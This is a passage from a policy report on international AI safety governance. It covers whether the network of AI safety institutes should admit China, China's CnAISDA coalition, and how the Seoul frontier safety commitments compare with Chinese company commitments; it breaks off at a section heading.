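Summits and the Network normally work by consensus. The political scientist Arild Underdal concluded that under such rules governments will adopt only "those measures acceptable to the least enthusiastic party" (quoted in Hovi and Sprinz, *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*).

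A government that wants little from an agreement loses little if the talks fail, so it can hold out until the others remove whatever it dislikes. Downs and colleagues give the example of a plan to protect the Mediterranean. Governments reached consensus by dropping any meaningful limits on dumping, and pollution then increased.

Unanimity is common, but the least willing government does not always get its way. Hovi and Sprinz found that in a database of environmental regimes, unanimity or consensus made up 79% of the decision rules used in practice, compared with 47% of those written into treaties. They point out that only governments whose participation is essential have a real veto. Other governments can sometimes win over a reluctant one with concessions, or isolate it. In the 1980s, Britain was the European Community member least willing to limit pollution from power stations. The other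 members compensated Britain's former allies, and Britain eventually gave way.

The order in which a forum adopts rules and admits members also matters. If every member must agree to adopt or change a rule, any one member can block a new rule or keep an existing one in force. Under that system, if the Network had adopted strict testing rules before admitting China, China could not have removed them alone, although it could have blocked new ones. Chacha and Nussipov make a related argument about trade in *The breadth-depth trade-off and varieties of preferential trade agreements*. They expect a trade-off between wide membership and deep commitments when a large group negotiates its first agreement, but not in follow-up agreements.

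Adding a government with a veto can make change harder or leave it as hard as before, as Hovi and Sprinz explain, and the newcomer may not be the least willing member. The Trump administration's open rejection of global AI governance suggests that the United States is already the Network member least willing to accept binding rules on testing. If so, admitting China might not weaken such rules any further. On surveillance or human rights, China would probably be the least willing member, so admitting it would weaken agreements more.

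### Letting members accept different duties

Gilligan showed that the trade-off in the earlier models depends on assuming that all members must accept the same policy. If each member can accept a different pollution limit, a reluctant country can promise a small cut while the others promise large ones. The others have no reason to relax their limits, since a country that wants to keep polluting gains nothing when its neighbours pollute more.

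He gave an example with five countries. Without a treaty, four would each emit 1 unit of pollution and the fifth would emit 2, for a total of 6. One of the four proposes a treaty.

| Emissions | Treaty with all five | Treaty without the reluctant country |
|---|---|---|
| Country that proposes the treaty | 0.51 | 0.47 |
| Each of the three other willing countries | 0.11 | 0.33 |
| Reluctant country | 1.34 | 2.00 |
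| Total | 2.18 | 3.47 |

In this model, adding the reluctant country makes the treaty deeper as well as broader. That country cuts its emissions by only a third, but three of the four willing countries cut more when it joins than when it stays out. They benefit from its cut, so the proposer can ask more of them and they still gain from the deal.

Some well-known agreements fit this result. The 1947 General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade soon included some of the world's most protectionist governments. The Montreal Protocol covered 82% of the world's consumption of ozone-depleting chemicals when it took effect, and it did not require members to reach the same level of emissions. By contrast, members of the European Community had to adopt a single external tariff, so some had to raise their tariffs on American frozen chicken, which started a trade dispute.

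AI agreements include both kinds. Everyone who signs a summit declaration accepts the same words, so the old trade-off should apply. Shared test methods are also most useful when everyone follows them, and Gilligan says his result may not hold where the purpose is to agree on a single policy. *Safer together* suggested that the Network's members could recognise each other's evaluations, so that all of them would accept one institute's test results as credible. Wider membership would be a particular problem there, because every member would have to trust the least reliable tester.

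However, duties on developers could differ between countries. The US government might promise outside tests before an American company sells access to a closed model, while the Chinese government might promise them before a Chinese company publishes a model's weights. CSIS suggested a similar approach in which governments would agree on how to measure qualities such as robustness, and each would decide how much to require, as they do for cars. China could then accept the shared measurement methods without accepting American or European limits.

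Governments could also negotiate a separate deal with each partner. Thompson and Verdier argue in *Multilateralism, Bilateralism and Regime Design* that offering every country the same agreement is wasteful because compliance costs differ, but that many tailored deals take more effort to negotiate. If the Network's ten members relied only on bilateral deals, they would need 45, and adding China would require ten more.

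Gilligan's model is too optimistic in two respects when applied to AI. First, he assumes that no treaty takes effect unless every invited country accepts. Yet in his example, the reluctant country would prefer the others to cut their emissions without it, and China or any other country might also prefer to stay out and leave the burden of caution to others. Second, he assumes that an invitation is harmless because the worst a new member can do is continue polluting, whereas a member of a testing network may learn secrets.

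### A worked example with invented numbers

Suppose a forum's value equals its coverage times its depth. Coverage is the share of the world's frontier AI development that takes place in member countries. Depth runs from 0, where members do only what they would have done anyway, to 1, where they cooperate perfectly. All the numbers below are invented, including the rival's 25% share of development.

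| Forum | Coverage | Depth | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small forum without the rival | 70% | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| Wide forum with weaker rules | 95% | 0.30 | 0.285 |
| Wide forum that breaks even | 95% | about 0.37 | 0.35 |
| Forum with two tiers | 95%, including a core of 70% | 0.30 for all, plus 0.20 for the core | 0.425 |

Admitting the rival is a mistake if depth falls from 0.50 to 0.30, because the loss from weaker rules exceeds the gain from wider coverage. It is worthwhile if depth stays above about 0.37.

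The two-tier forum is worth 0.95 × 0.30 for the shared work plus 0.70 × 0.20 for the core's additional work, or 0.425 in total. It does best because, as in Gilligan's model, the core members keep their depth of 0.50 and the rival adds to what they achieve. If the rival's presence made the core members less ambitious, the two-tier forum would still do better than the small forum until their depth fell to about 0.39.

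The formula doesn't account for leaks. The rival's participation makes the two-tier forum worth only 0.075 more than the small one, so even a modest expected loss from leaks could cancel the gain. Core members can reduce this risk by keeping sensitive work to themselves, but some contact between the tiers is unavoidable.

It also leaves out changes over time. If regular meetings built enough trust to raise the wide forum's depth by 0.02 a year, it would overtake the small forum after four years, provided the small forum's depth did not also rise. Depth could also fall if relations with the rival got worse.

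The most doubtful assumption, at least for open-weight models, is that members' restraint is worth the same whatever outsiders do. If members hold back a dangerous model and a company elsewhere publishes a similar one eight months later, the members have only delayed its release by eight months. If outsiders undo half of what the small forum achieves, its value falls to 0.175, and even the wide forum with weaker rules is better, as long as those rules cover the release of dangerous models.

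Such small changes alter the ranking, so the example cannot settle whether to admit China. But the argument for keeping a forum small depends on the small forum reaching fairly deep agreements, and the summits and the Network provide some evidence about that.

### How deep the existing forums are

The Bletchley Park summit offers the closest comparison between a larger and a smaller group, because the same host produced a text with each in two days. China joined the declaration but not the testing paper, which was more specific but equally voluntary.

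At Seoul, the ministers' statement had more signatories than the leaders' declaration and was more specific about dangerous abilities. China signed neither, so its absence might have helped the ministers to be specific. But the number of signatories clearly did not decide how much detail they could agree on. The Paris and New Delhi texts had even more signatories and were vaguer, but mostly for reasons other than the size of the group.

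Bernauer, Kalbhenn and colleagues (2013), in *Is there a "Depth versus Participation" dilemma in international cooperation?*, argue that the usual trade-off between an agreement's depth and the number of countries that join is too simple, because depth has several dimensions, including how specific the agreement is. The AI texts support this, since an agreement can name the abilities that make a model dangerous without requiring any government to act on them.

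The Network is the clearest evidence that a small membership does not guarantee deep agreement. Its ten members took 20 months from their first meeting to complete their guide for evaluators. The guide, which UK AISI describes as a complement to existing guidance, does not oblige any government to test a model or act on a bad result. The G7 is smaller still, and CSIS notes that the G7's code of conduct calls for "robust" and "trustworthy" AI without technical definitions of either word.

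Guey, Bougault and colleagues (2026) make a rougher but wider comparison in *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)*. They scored 15 international AI instruments and institutions on how open they are, from 0 to 1, and counted how many of five formal features each has, such as a budget and voting rules. The Network scored 0.25 for openness and had three of the five features. The Bletchley summit scored 0.60 and had two, and UNESCO's recommendation on AI ethics, which is open to all countries, scored 1 and had three.

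Across all 15 cases, the two scores correlate at about −0.35, so broader bodies tend to have slightly less formal structure, but with so few cases the pattern could easily be chance. The scores also depend on judgement, and a body can have a budget and voting rules without requiring much of its members.

The EU's AI Act received the highest score for formal structure, and it imposes binding duties on developers. The EU has 27 members and the Network has ten, but the EU's members had already accepted majority voting and common enforcement. The Network's governments have not given it any such powers. Excluding a reluctant government does little to deepen an agreement if the remaining ones do not want binding rules either.

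A small membership may still have practical benefits. CSIS warned that expansion could dilute the Network's "current nimbleness and consensus", and the members had completed three joint testing exercises by July 2025. China's presence could have slowed that work or made the testers less frank. Speed and frankness are reasonable grounds for keeping some meetings small, but there were no strong rules for China to weaken.

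### Ways to admit China part of the way

Before the Network's first meeting, Adan and colleagues proposed three levels of participation.

| Tier | Who could join | What they could do |
|---|---|---|
| Core members | Countries with established safety institutes or equivalent bodies | Vote, lead working groups and use all shared resources |
| Associate members | Countries whose government work on AI safety is still new, or that core members are reluctant to work with closely | Join working groups, use some shared resources and observe decisions |
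| Observers | Other governments, international organisations, universities and companies | Advise on particular projects, with no part in decisions |

#### China as an associate member

Adan and colleagues suggested that China could become an associate member. It could then work with the other members where their interests overlapped, without the core members having to deal with it on subjects such as human rights. They compared this to China's partial access at Bletchley Park.

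Tiered membership is common outside AI governance. The World Trade Organization and the Financial Action Task Force, which sets rules against money laundering, both have versions of it. AI governance has some too. *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) notes that by 2024 the OECD's recommendation on AI had 47 adherents, nine of them from outside the organisation. But it describes these nine as like-minded, so they are a weak precedent for admitting a rival.

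The most obvious problem with associate membership is its lower status. Given its capabilities and its counterpart to a safety institute, China would seem to belong in the core tier, so other members would be ranking it lower for political reasons. Beijing insists on equality in talks about AI, and would find a permanent lower rank harder to accept than missing a session at a summit.

*A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tabassi, Renda and Wyckoff, 2026) describes China's ambition to build an alternative set of institutions for AI governance. If China can lead its own organisation, it has less reason to accept a junior place in one led by others.

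Tiers could also leave the associates with very little to do. Suppose the core members in the worked example moved almost everything useful into their own meetings, and the depth of the shared work fell from 0.30 to 0.05. Even with a seat for China, the forum would be worth about 0.36, hardly more than the small forum's 0.35.

Someone would also have to manage the tiers. *Safer together* compared a secretariat that rotates among members, one based permanently in a single country and one inside an international organisation. A rotating secretariat could reopen the question of China's status with each new host. One based permanently in a single country might look biased towards that country's friends. A secretariat inside the UN would give the Network wider legitimacy, but UN procedures could slow the response to new risks and reduce attention to frontier AI.

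#### Chinese experts as observers

Admitting individual experts or institutions would avoid much of the argument about China's rank. Adan and colleagues suggested the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which developed OpenCompass, a widely used evaluation platform, and a set of tests covering biological, chemical and cyber weapons. They also suggested CAICT, which has its own testing platform, and four Chinese co-authors of a paper on extreme AI risks.

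Observer status is best suited to exchanging technical knowledge. Observers could explain how Chinese testers work and take useful methods home. But they could not promise anything on behalf of Chinese developers or the government, so coverage in the worked example would stay at 70%. Some, such as CAICT, would also not be independent of the state.

#### Entry tests and outside partnerships

CSIS proposed that new members should first show they have enough expertise to contribute. That test would keep out governments with little to offer, but China would probably pass it. CSIS also argued that members who contribute more money, staff and expertise should have more say. Applied evenly, that rule could give China a large role, even though CSIS urged the United States to lead the Network.

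For countries that do not join, CSIS recommended partnerships with organisations such as the G20, which includes China. *Safer together* similarly suggested working with a centre for AI cooperation between China and the other BRICS countries, which include Brazil, Russia, India and South Africa. Such partnerships would expose few secrets, but testers would have to communicate through diplomats, and the details of a test are easily lost that way.

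#### Working groups on single subjects

A working group brings together only the members that want to work on a particular problem. Adan and colleagues recommended such groups partly because, if all the members of a growing network try to do everything together, they may agree only on what every member will accept. They thought short projects would suit Chinese institutions especially well, since any difficulties would end with the project and members could use the experience to decide whether to continue.

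They identified several low-risk subjects, including how governments set up their institutes, what counts as an AI incident and which software testers use. They would leave methods for testing national security risks to institutes whose governments already share intelligence. A group on incident definitions could therefore include China without helping it build a weapon or a better model.

Working groups have their own drawbacks. In 2024 the more established institutes had only about 20 to 30 staff each, according to CSIS, so they could not join many groups at once. Separating the subjects also makes bargaining harder. A government may accept a proposal it dislikes in exchange for progress on another, but negotiators in a group with a single subject have little to trade.

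Even so, a short project on incident definitions is the best of these designs to try first. The members already choose which joint tests to join, so they could invite a Chinese institution to one project without creating membership tiers or deciding whether China should ever become a member. They would still need the American government not to object.

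## The China AI Safety and Development Association

The China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) is a coalition of eight Chinese research institutions that represents China in talks with foreign safety institutes. Its founders call it China's equivalent of those institutes, but it has no known staff, budget or testing programme of its own, so its members would have to provide almost everything it could offer a foreign partner.

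### Members and structure

Two of the founding members are universities, Tsinghua and Peking. Four are research institutes: the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI), the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the Institute of Automation of the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The other two, CAICT and CCID, belong to the industry ministry. DigiChina noted that the founders left out the AI safety bodies that Beijing and Shanghai had set up in 2024, although their names are closer to those of foreign institutes. The Shanghai body had produced no news since its launch, according to *AI Safety in China*, Concordia AI's review of that year.

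The fullest account of CnAISDA is Singer, Elmgren and Guest's 2025 study for the Carnegie Endowment, *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute*. They drew on dozens of interviews and hundreds of Chinese-language media reports and Communist Party documents. They think a coalition saved the government from having to choose among the institutions that wanted the role.

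CnAISDA is centred on Tsinghua, which provides its address, its telephone number and many of its experts. But nobody seems to run it from day to day. In February 2025, DigiChina found ten experts on its website and no director. In Geopolitechs' *notes from the paris ai action summit*, an analyst who attended side events described it as a loose network with no secretariat or executive body. That October, *Is China Serious About AI Safety?*, written by the Carnegie researchers for AI Frontiers, reported that it still had no dedicated staff, budget or Chinese-language website. The British institute, by comparison, started with about £50 million a year and more than 100 full-time staff. The English-only website suggests that CnAISDA's founders were mainly addressing foreigners.

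### The leading figures and their access

Andrew Yao is the only person in China to have won the Turing Award, the best-known prize in computer science. He leads Tsinghua's College of AI, and Xi Jinping has publicly praised his scientific work in a letter. He is among the most outspoken Chinese scientists on extreme risks from AI. In a 2024 speech in Shanghai, he said people had found a way to "create a new species" many times more powerful than themselves, and that without action "we are going to be eliminated".

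Xue Lan is the dean of I-AIIG at Tsinghua and advises the State Council, China's cabinet. He chaired the science ministry's advisory committee that published a set of ethical norms in 2021, including one that AI should always remain under human control.

Fu Ying, a former vice-minister of foreign affairs, is CnAISDA's main public spokesperson, although its website does not list her. She leads CISS, the Tsinghua centre that has long discussed AI and security with American think tanks. In a newspaper article on the launch, she argued that open-source models can be safer than closed ones because outsiders can find their faults more easily. She was disagreeing with Yoshua Bengio, who has warned that publishing increasingly powerful models could be catastrophic.

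A fourth figure, Zeng Yi of the Institute of Automation, has briefed the UN Security Council on AI and directs the Beijing safety body that the coalition left out. In April 2026 he and Xue joined US senator Bernie Sanders on a panel about the existential threat from AI. Xue complained there that international agreements on AI were "fragmented", according to *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026), a memo from the American research organisation MIRI.

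Chinese officials often get policy ideas from academics, so they may well listen to those in the association. Foreigners also know and trust these academics, which helps because the association has no office to contact. But a professor who advises the cabinet can't order a developer to delay a model, and a foreign government can't assume that Chinese officials will agree with what Yao or Xue says abroad.

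### An unclear tie to the government

Fu wrote that several institutions had established CnAISDA with government support, but did not say which department had provided it. Singer and colleagues suspected the National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), the economic planning ministry, which had recently taken on a larger role in AI policy. In July 2025 Huo Fupeng, who directs an innovation centre at the NDRC, said publicly that the founders had acted "with the support of the government". Concordia AI's *Special Edition* on that year's World AI Conference (WAIC) calls this the first such confirmation by an official.

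Huo's statement makes the commission a likely sponsor, but nobody has explained whom CnAISDA reports to or what it may agree to on the government's behalf. DigiChina found no clear sign that CnAISDA was a formal government office, though all its members are subject to state supervision. This ambiguity is somewhat useful to Beijing, which can let well-connected experts explore an idea with foreigners and disown it later. It also means that any understanding foreigners reach with CnAISDA may not bind anyone.

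### The Chinese name

CnAISDA's Chinese name, 中国人工智能发展与安全研究网络, means "China AI Development and Safety Research Network". Official Chinese policy calls for equal emphasis on development and *anquan*, so a body with a mandate for safety alone would have looked odd in Beijing. Singer and colleagues suggest that the founders put safety before development in the English name to emphasise safety to foreign audiences.

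The English name also has "association" where the Chinese has "network", perhaps to avoid confusion with the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. The founders had not settled on an English name by the launch. Fu's article called CnAISDA a network, and I-AIIG used two word orders for the name in the English version of one news item. "Research network" is the more accurate description, because the members do research and CnAISDA connects them.

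### How it differs from the British and American institutes

| | CnAISDA | UK AISI | CAISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal status | Coalition of existing institutions; exact tie to the government unclear | Government body | Part of NIST, a government agency |
| Tests models | No, but several members do | Yes | Yes |
| Speaks abroad | Yes, as its main task; outside the Network | Yes; coordinates the Network | Yes; member of the Network |
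| Power over companies | None known | Mostly depends on developers' cooperation | Mostly depends on developers' cooperation |

The association differs from UK AISI and CAISI less in formal power than in what it does. Both institutes have their own testers, who have gained experience testing successive models and can tell foreign colleagues exactly what they did.

In China, the association's members have that experience. The Shanghai AI Laboratory is probably the most capable of them. It builds large models, runs the OpenCompass evaluation platform, and with Concordia AI published a framework in July 2025 for managing severe risks from general-purpose models. The two organisations then tested 18 leading models, Chinese and foreign, for warning signs such as skill at hacking, help with biological weapons, deception and self-replication. The laboratory used Inspect, the British institute's testing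 software. The Carnegie paper described this as a significant step forward for Chinese risk evaluation, which had previously paid little attention to several of these dangers, but still judged Chinese evaluation far less mature than British and American work.

A laboratory's skill does not give it authority, however. Paul Triolo, who visited the Shanghai conference, writes in *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues) that he found little public evidence that the Shanghai AI Laboratory can legally demand unreleased models from companies such as Alibaba or DeepSeek, or that its findings automatically affect whether regulators approve a model. CAICT's safety assessments also seem to be voluntary. ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations* reports that CAICT invited companies to register for the 2026 round when it launched.

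Ministries and regulators, above all the Cyberspace Administration of China, hold legal power over Chinese developers. Rules from 2023 require companies offering generative AI to carry out safety assessments, but these are mainly meant to keep politically sensitive content out of the models' answers. CnAISDA has no known role in that system.

Triolo thinks foreigners were wrong to look for a single Chinese safety institute. He says institutions in Shanghai build much of the infrastructure for testing models, while those in Beijing work out which risks to test for and what standards to apply. Chinese governments have also managed semiconductors and biotechnology through overlapping bodies. He may well be right about how the work gets done, but this arrangement is less convenient for a foreign institute, which would have to deal with several organisations to get what a single institute in London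 or Washington can provide.

### Where it came from

DigiChina presented CnAISDA as China's bid to take part in international AI safety talks after the Network had left it out. On this reading, exclusion prompted Beijing to create a safety body that the Network's members could admit. Singer and colleagues put more weight on a group of Chinese experts who had worried about severe AI risks for years and who gained standing at home because foreigners had included them. If they are right, the Bletchley Park summit and the scientific exchanges around it deserve part of the credit for CnAISDA.

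The timing suggests that exclusion was not the original cause. Singer and colleagues write that some Chinese experts began to want a counterpart when Britain and the United States announced their institutes in November 2023, a year before the Network first met. At a BAAI conference in June 2024, several Chinese panellists welcomed the idea after the US-based physicist Max Tegmark raised it. The same month, Zeng announced a "Chinese AI Safety Network". In September, he showed a slide at the United Nations that named a "China AI Development and Safety Research Network" and presented it as roughly similar to a safety institute. DigiChina found a website from that month with the same Chinese name, but it listed no people or organisations.

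All of this happened before the San Francisco meeting, but some of it came after leaders met in Seoul without China in May and agreed to develop a network. When Yao and Zhang Ya-Qin called for a Chinese institute that July, they cited the growing network as a reason. The prospect of being left out therefore probably added urgency to an idea that already had supporters.

China's capacity for safety work also predated the coalition. In IAPS's *Chinese AI Safety Institute Counterparts*, first published in October 2024, Elmgren and Guest searched public sources for government-linked institutions doing the same work as the British and American institutes. They recommended five as the most promising partners: CAICT, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, BAAI, I-AIIG and TC260, a committee that writes national technical standards. Four months later, all but TC260 were part of CnAISDA, with I-AIIG included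 through its university. The founders had created very little new capacity. They had given existing institutions a shared name to use abroad, which would have been pointless without foreign institutes to talk to.

Singer and colleagues believe that the government's support came mainly from a wish to take part in global discussions, while the experts were sincerely worried about catastrophe. CnAISDA's design fits the government's wish better. In July 2024, the party leadership set a goal of creating a system for supervising AI safety, which many observers took as a sign that a national testing institute was coming. CnAISDA, which appeared in February 2025, was instead a body for talking to foreigners and had no supervisory role.

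The Carnegie account's evidence that the Bletchley Park summit raised the experts' standing is mostly that their standing rose afterward. Chinese scientists had discussed loss of control since the late 2010s and might have won official backing without the summit. Because the study relies heavily on interviews, it may also give too much credit to individuals and too little to decisions inside ministries, which outsiders cannot observe.

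Even so, the second reading explains more. It accounts for CnAISDA's founders, Tsinghua's prominence and the attention to catastrophic risk, a concern that was fading from the summits by then. France and India had announced their own institutes the previous month without discussing loss of control. The first reading mainly explains why the coalition focuses on engagement abroad. An invitation to join the Network might have had much the same effect, since Beijing would then also have needed to name a representative.

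### From the Paris launch to the 2026 workshop

CnAISDA debuted on 11 February 2025 at an official side event of the Paris summit. More than 60 specialists took part, more than 150 people registered at the venue, and over 140,000 watched online, according to the account by Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance, *“China AI Development and Safety Association” Successfully Hosted an Official Side Event* (2025). Xue chaired, Yao spoke, and the foreign guests included Tegmark and Duncan Cass-Beggs, who runs a programme on global AI risks at a Canadian think tank. Cass-Beggs said that a global network of safety institutes would be key to governing AI safely, and that preventing loss of control depends on coordination among the few countries with the most advanced technology.

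The organisers circulated a document with six proposals. They wanted the United Nations to be the main forum for consultations on governance, and they wanted safety institutes from around the world to discuss common risks. They called for scientific agreement on "risks and red lines", joint efforts to keep AI from terrorists and organised crime, and help with safety testing in developing countries. They also wanted the world to be able to curb the spread of dangerous models, which is an ambitious aim for China because its companies publish their models' weights.

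In the English version, governments and scientists are to "set early warning thresholds" for systems that may pose catastrophic or existential risks, while the Chinese version mentions only early warning of such systems, not thresholds. Thresholds would be a much more demanding commitment, because somebody has to decide where they lie and what happens when a model crosses one. Ministers had promised in Seoul to work on such thresholds, but China did not sign. The difference may just be loose translation, but a foreign negotiator should ask which version the Chinese side means.

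CnAISDA's next major public appearance was a three-hour plenary on development and safety, which it organised at WAIC in Shanghai in July 2025. Concordia AI reports that the conference had never before devoted a main forum or plenary explicitly to AI safety. Geoffrey Hinton, Bengio, Yao and Xue spoke. Yu Xiaohui, the head of CAICT, warned that people could misuse advanced AI for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Concordia AI considered his remarks significant because CAICT tests models, advises the government and helps to set standards. At the same session, the organisers released a revised version of the safety commitments for Chinese AI companies that CAICT and an industry alliance had first published the previous December.

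A year later, on 18 July 2026, CnAISDA held a smaller, more technical event during WAIC, a closed evening workshop on frontier AI safety and critical infrastructure with three Tsinghua institutes and the Academy of Contemporary China and World Studies. Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance reports in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) that more than 70 people took part. They included members of conference delegations from Britain, the United States, Singapore, South Korea, India and the Netherlands, and science officials from foreign embassies.

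Yao opened with his team's work on safety benchmarks and on automating the evaluation of frontier models. He named misuse, loss of control over long tasks and "cognitive erosion" as the main dangers. Xue spoke about assessing national AI capabilities. Xu Wei of Tsinghua presented safety benchmarks, and Xu Jia of the Shanghai AI Laboratory explained a "maturity model" for safety, which is generally a scale for rating how well an organisation manages something. The published account mentions critical infrastructure only in the event's title, so it is unclear how much anyone discussed it. Participants also discussed whether countries could recognise each other's standards and what role safety institutes should have.

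The workshop is modest evidence of progress. Specialists who compare testing methods in private can be franker than speakers at public events, and CnAISDA now says it will advance research on evaluating frontier models as well as promote dialogue. But the research presented came from Tsinghua and the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which would have done it anyway. Seventeen months after the launch, CnAISDA's own known output consisted of events and documents.

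### Whether WAICO replaced it

In September 2025 the Chinese policy newsletter Geopolitechs wrote that the planned World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China promotes, was "set to replace" CnAISDA as China's main vehicle for AI safety governance (*China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks*).

That has not happened so far. Governments signed the agreement to establish WAICO in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and CnAISDA held its workshop in the same city two days later. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* (2026) reported that WAICO was still settling its leadership and governance in August. On 3 November, an NDRC official said that WAICO had 38 founding members and that China was still working to bring it into operation, according to *China fördert konkreten Betrieb von Weltorganisation für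 KI-Zusammenarbeit* (2026), a German-language report from Chinese state media.

The prediction probably misunderstood the purposes of the two bodies. WAICO is an intergovernmental organisation that works mainly on spreading AI to developing countries, and it cannot speak for China alone. A British tester who wants to compare methods with Chinese colleagues would have little reason to go through it. WAICO could still sideline CnAISDA by drawing away officials' attention and money, especially if the same commission supports both.

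Chinese regulators may be a more immediate rival to CnAISDA. On 18 November 2026, the Cyberspace Administration of China met Singapore's media and technology regulator in Beijing to discuss AI governance, including standards, safety risks and international cooperation. According to its notice, *中国—新加坡人工智能治理交流会议在京举行* (2026), the two sides agreed to deepen their work together. The notice does not mention CnAISDA. Governments that want an answer from someone with legal power can evidently meet Chinese regulators without going through CnAISDA.

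### What would make it a credible partner

No foreign safety institute appears to have announced a joint test or research project with CnAISDA. The known contacts, such as Singapore's work with BAAI, are with individual Chinese institutions and began before CnAISDA's launch. People from several countries with safety institutes came to the July 2026 workshop, but I-AIIG's account lists none of those institutes as participants.

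The leading figures also have ways to reach foreigners without CnAISDA. Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤* (2026) reports that Yao met Bengio and other scientists at the Royal Society in London in April 2026, as part of a series of dialogues they had helped to start in 2023. CnAISDA could add an official channel between institutions that would continue after the current generation of professors retires.

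CnAISDA would first need a small permanent secretariat to handle safety warnings from abroad. If a foreign tester discovered that a Chinese open-weight model could help someone make a pathogen, the tester would need to know whom to tell, and that person would need to know which company and ministry to call. A handful of staff could do this, but the government would have to say which department backs CnAISDA and how quickly officials would act on a warning.

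For joint testing, CnAISDA would need access to Chinese models before release, either through a legal power or through agreements with developers, and a way to obtain its members' results. It would also have to deal with conflicts of interest, because the Shanghai AI Laboratory both develops models and evaluates those of its competitors. Triolo sees the lack of a trusted, independent national evaluation capability as the main gap in the Chinese system. Publishing CnAISDA's full methods and scores would help foreign testers judge the quality of its work.

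The partners would also have to agree on the subject. Alvin Wang Graylin, another visitor to the 2026 conference, heard from people close to the regulators that "safety" in practice means security and control of information. Misuse of AI for weapons received less attention. Loss of control was largely missing from the developers' priorities, though some safety institutions were taking it more seriously. Graylin thinks proposals about stopping criminals and terrorists have a better chance than proposals about runaway AI. CnAISDA's founders care about both risks, so a foreign partner might find them more willing to discuss loss of control than the companies that develop the models.

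Some of the obstacles are outside CnAISDA's control. BAAI's place on the US Entity List does not forbid all contact, but according to the Carnegie paper, the boundaries are unclear for a technical subject like AI, and the listing is likely to discourage people from attempting contact. A better-organised CnAISDA would face the same problem in Washington, but would have a better chance with Britain or Singapore, which have already dealt with Chinese safety researchers.

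A foreign institute could propose a narrow project to one CnAISDA member without waiting for the association to acquire staff and powers. For example, the project could compare how the Shanghai AI Laboratory and UK AISI use the same Inspect software on the same open-weight model. CnAISDA would only have to make the introduction and find out whether the Chinese government objects.

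## Safety commitments by Chinese AI companies

CnAISDA has no known power over the companies that build China's AI models, so foreign governments worried about those models have reason to seek promises from the companies themselves. Three Chinese developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which Britain and South Korea announced at the Seoul summit in May 2024, and 17 signed a Chinese text in December 2024. The Chinese text resembles the Seoul one but leaves out its most demanding part, a promise not to release a model that is too dangerous. Chinese companies have published little to show that they are keeping either set of promises.

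### What companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen developers initially signed the safety commitments from the 2024 AI Seoul Summit, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Mistral AI, OpenAI and xAI. Zhipu AI, now called Z.ai, was the only Chinese one. The full text is in AGORA, an archive of AI policy documents, under the title *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024).

Under the main promises, a company first decides which severe risks would be intolerable and sets thresholds for them. A threshold might be that a model could guide a beginner through making a pathogen. The company then assesses its models against the thresholds before release and, where appropriate, before and during training. If a model comes too close to a threshold, the company adds safeguards. If the safeguards cannot keep the risk below the threshold, the company promises "not to develop or deploy a model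 or system at all".

The signatories also promised to publish a safety framework explaining how they would do this, due by the Paris summit in February 2025. This is the easiest promise to check because anyone can see whether a framework exists. The others are harder because each company sets its own thresholds and may keep some details private.

The promises apply only to frontier models, which the signatories defined as those that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". A Chinese developer several months behind the best American companies could argue that it has no such model, so the promises don't apply to it. The UK government evidently did not expect this, since it announced that companies "including from China and the UAE" had promised to hold back dangerous models.

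Singer (2025) reports in *DeepSeek and Other Chinese Firms Converge with Western Companies on AI Promises* that the organisers approached Chinese companies before the summit, and thinks that those that did not sign the commitments may still have been interested. Two more Chinese companies joined on 7 February 2025. MLex (2025) identified them as MiniMax, which makes language models and character chatbots, and 01.AI, founded by the former Google executive Kai-Fu Lee. The Paris summit opened three days later, so neither had a realistic chance of publishing a framework by the deadline. Alibaba and DeepSeek had still not signed by mid-2026.

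### The Chinese version

China's Artificial Intelligence Industry Alliance, which is guided by the industry ministry, published its own safety commitments in December 2024. AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Commitments (China AI Industry Alliance)* (2024) lists 17 signatories, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei, Tencent and ByteDance's cloud business. The list also includes Zhipu, MiniMax and 01.AI, the three Chinese companies that signed the Seoul commitments. Moonshot AI is not listed as a signatory to either set of commitments.

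| Subject | Seoul commitments, May 2024 | Chinese commitments, December 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Risk limits | Thresholds for intolerable risk, with specific examples | "Realistic" safety baselines, not defined |
| If a model exceeds the limit | Do not develop or deploy it unless safeguards reduce the risk enough | No equivalent |
| Testing | Assess severe risks before release and, where appropriate, during training | Test every model before release or update, especially for use in fields such as medicine, finance and law |
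| Publication | Safety framework by February 2025; abilities and limitations of models | Safety measures, abilities, limitations and potential risks; no framework or deadline |
| Security | Protect unreleased model weights; guard against insiders | Detailed duties on training data, user data and infrastructure |
| Open release | Not mentioned | Take "appropriate safety measures" |
| Models covered | Frontier models only | AI models in general |

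Singer found similar and sometimes identical wording in the two texts, including promises to do red-teaming, in which testers attack a model to find its weaknesses. He concluded that the Seoul commitments had probably inspired the Chinese ones directly. In some respects the Chinese signatories promised more. They said they would test updates as well as new models, watch for tampering with their training data, and prepare a response to security incidents.

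The most important difference is still that the Chinese commitments don't include a promise to stop. A company can set a baseline, find that its model falls below it and release the model anyway without breaking the commitments. This matters especially for companies that publish their models' weights. Singer suggests that Beijing was relying on AI for economic growth and did not want to appear to be overregulating the industry after its earlier crackdown on technology companies.

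#### The revision of July 2025

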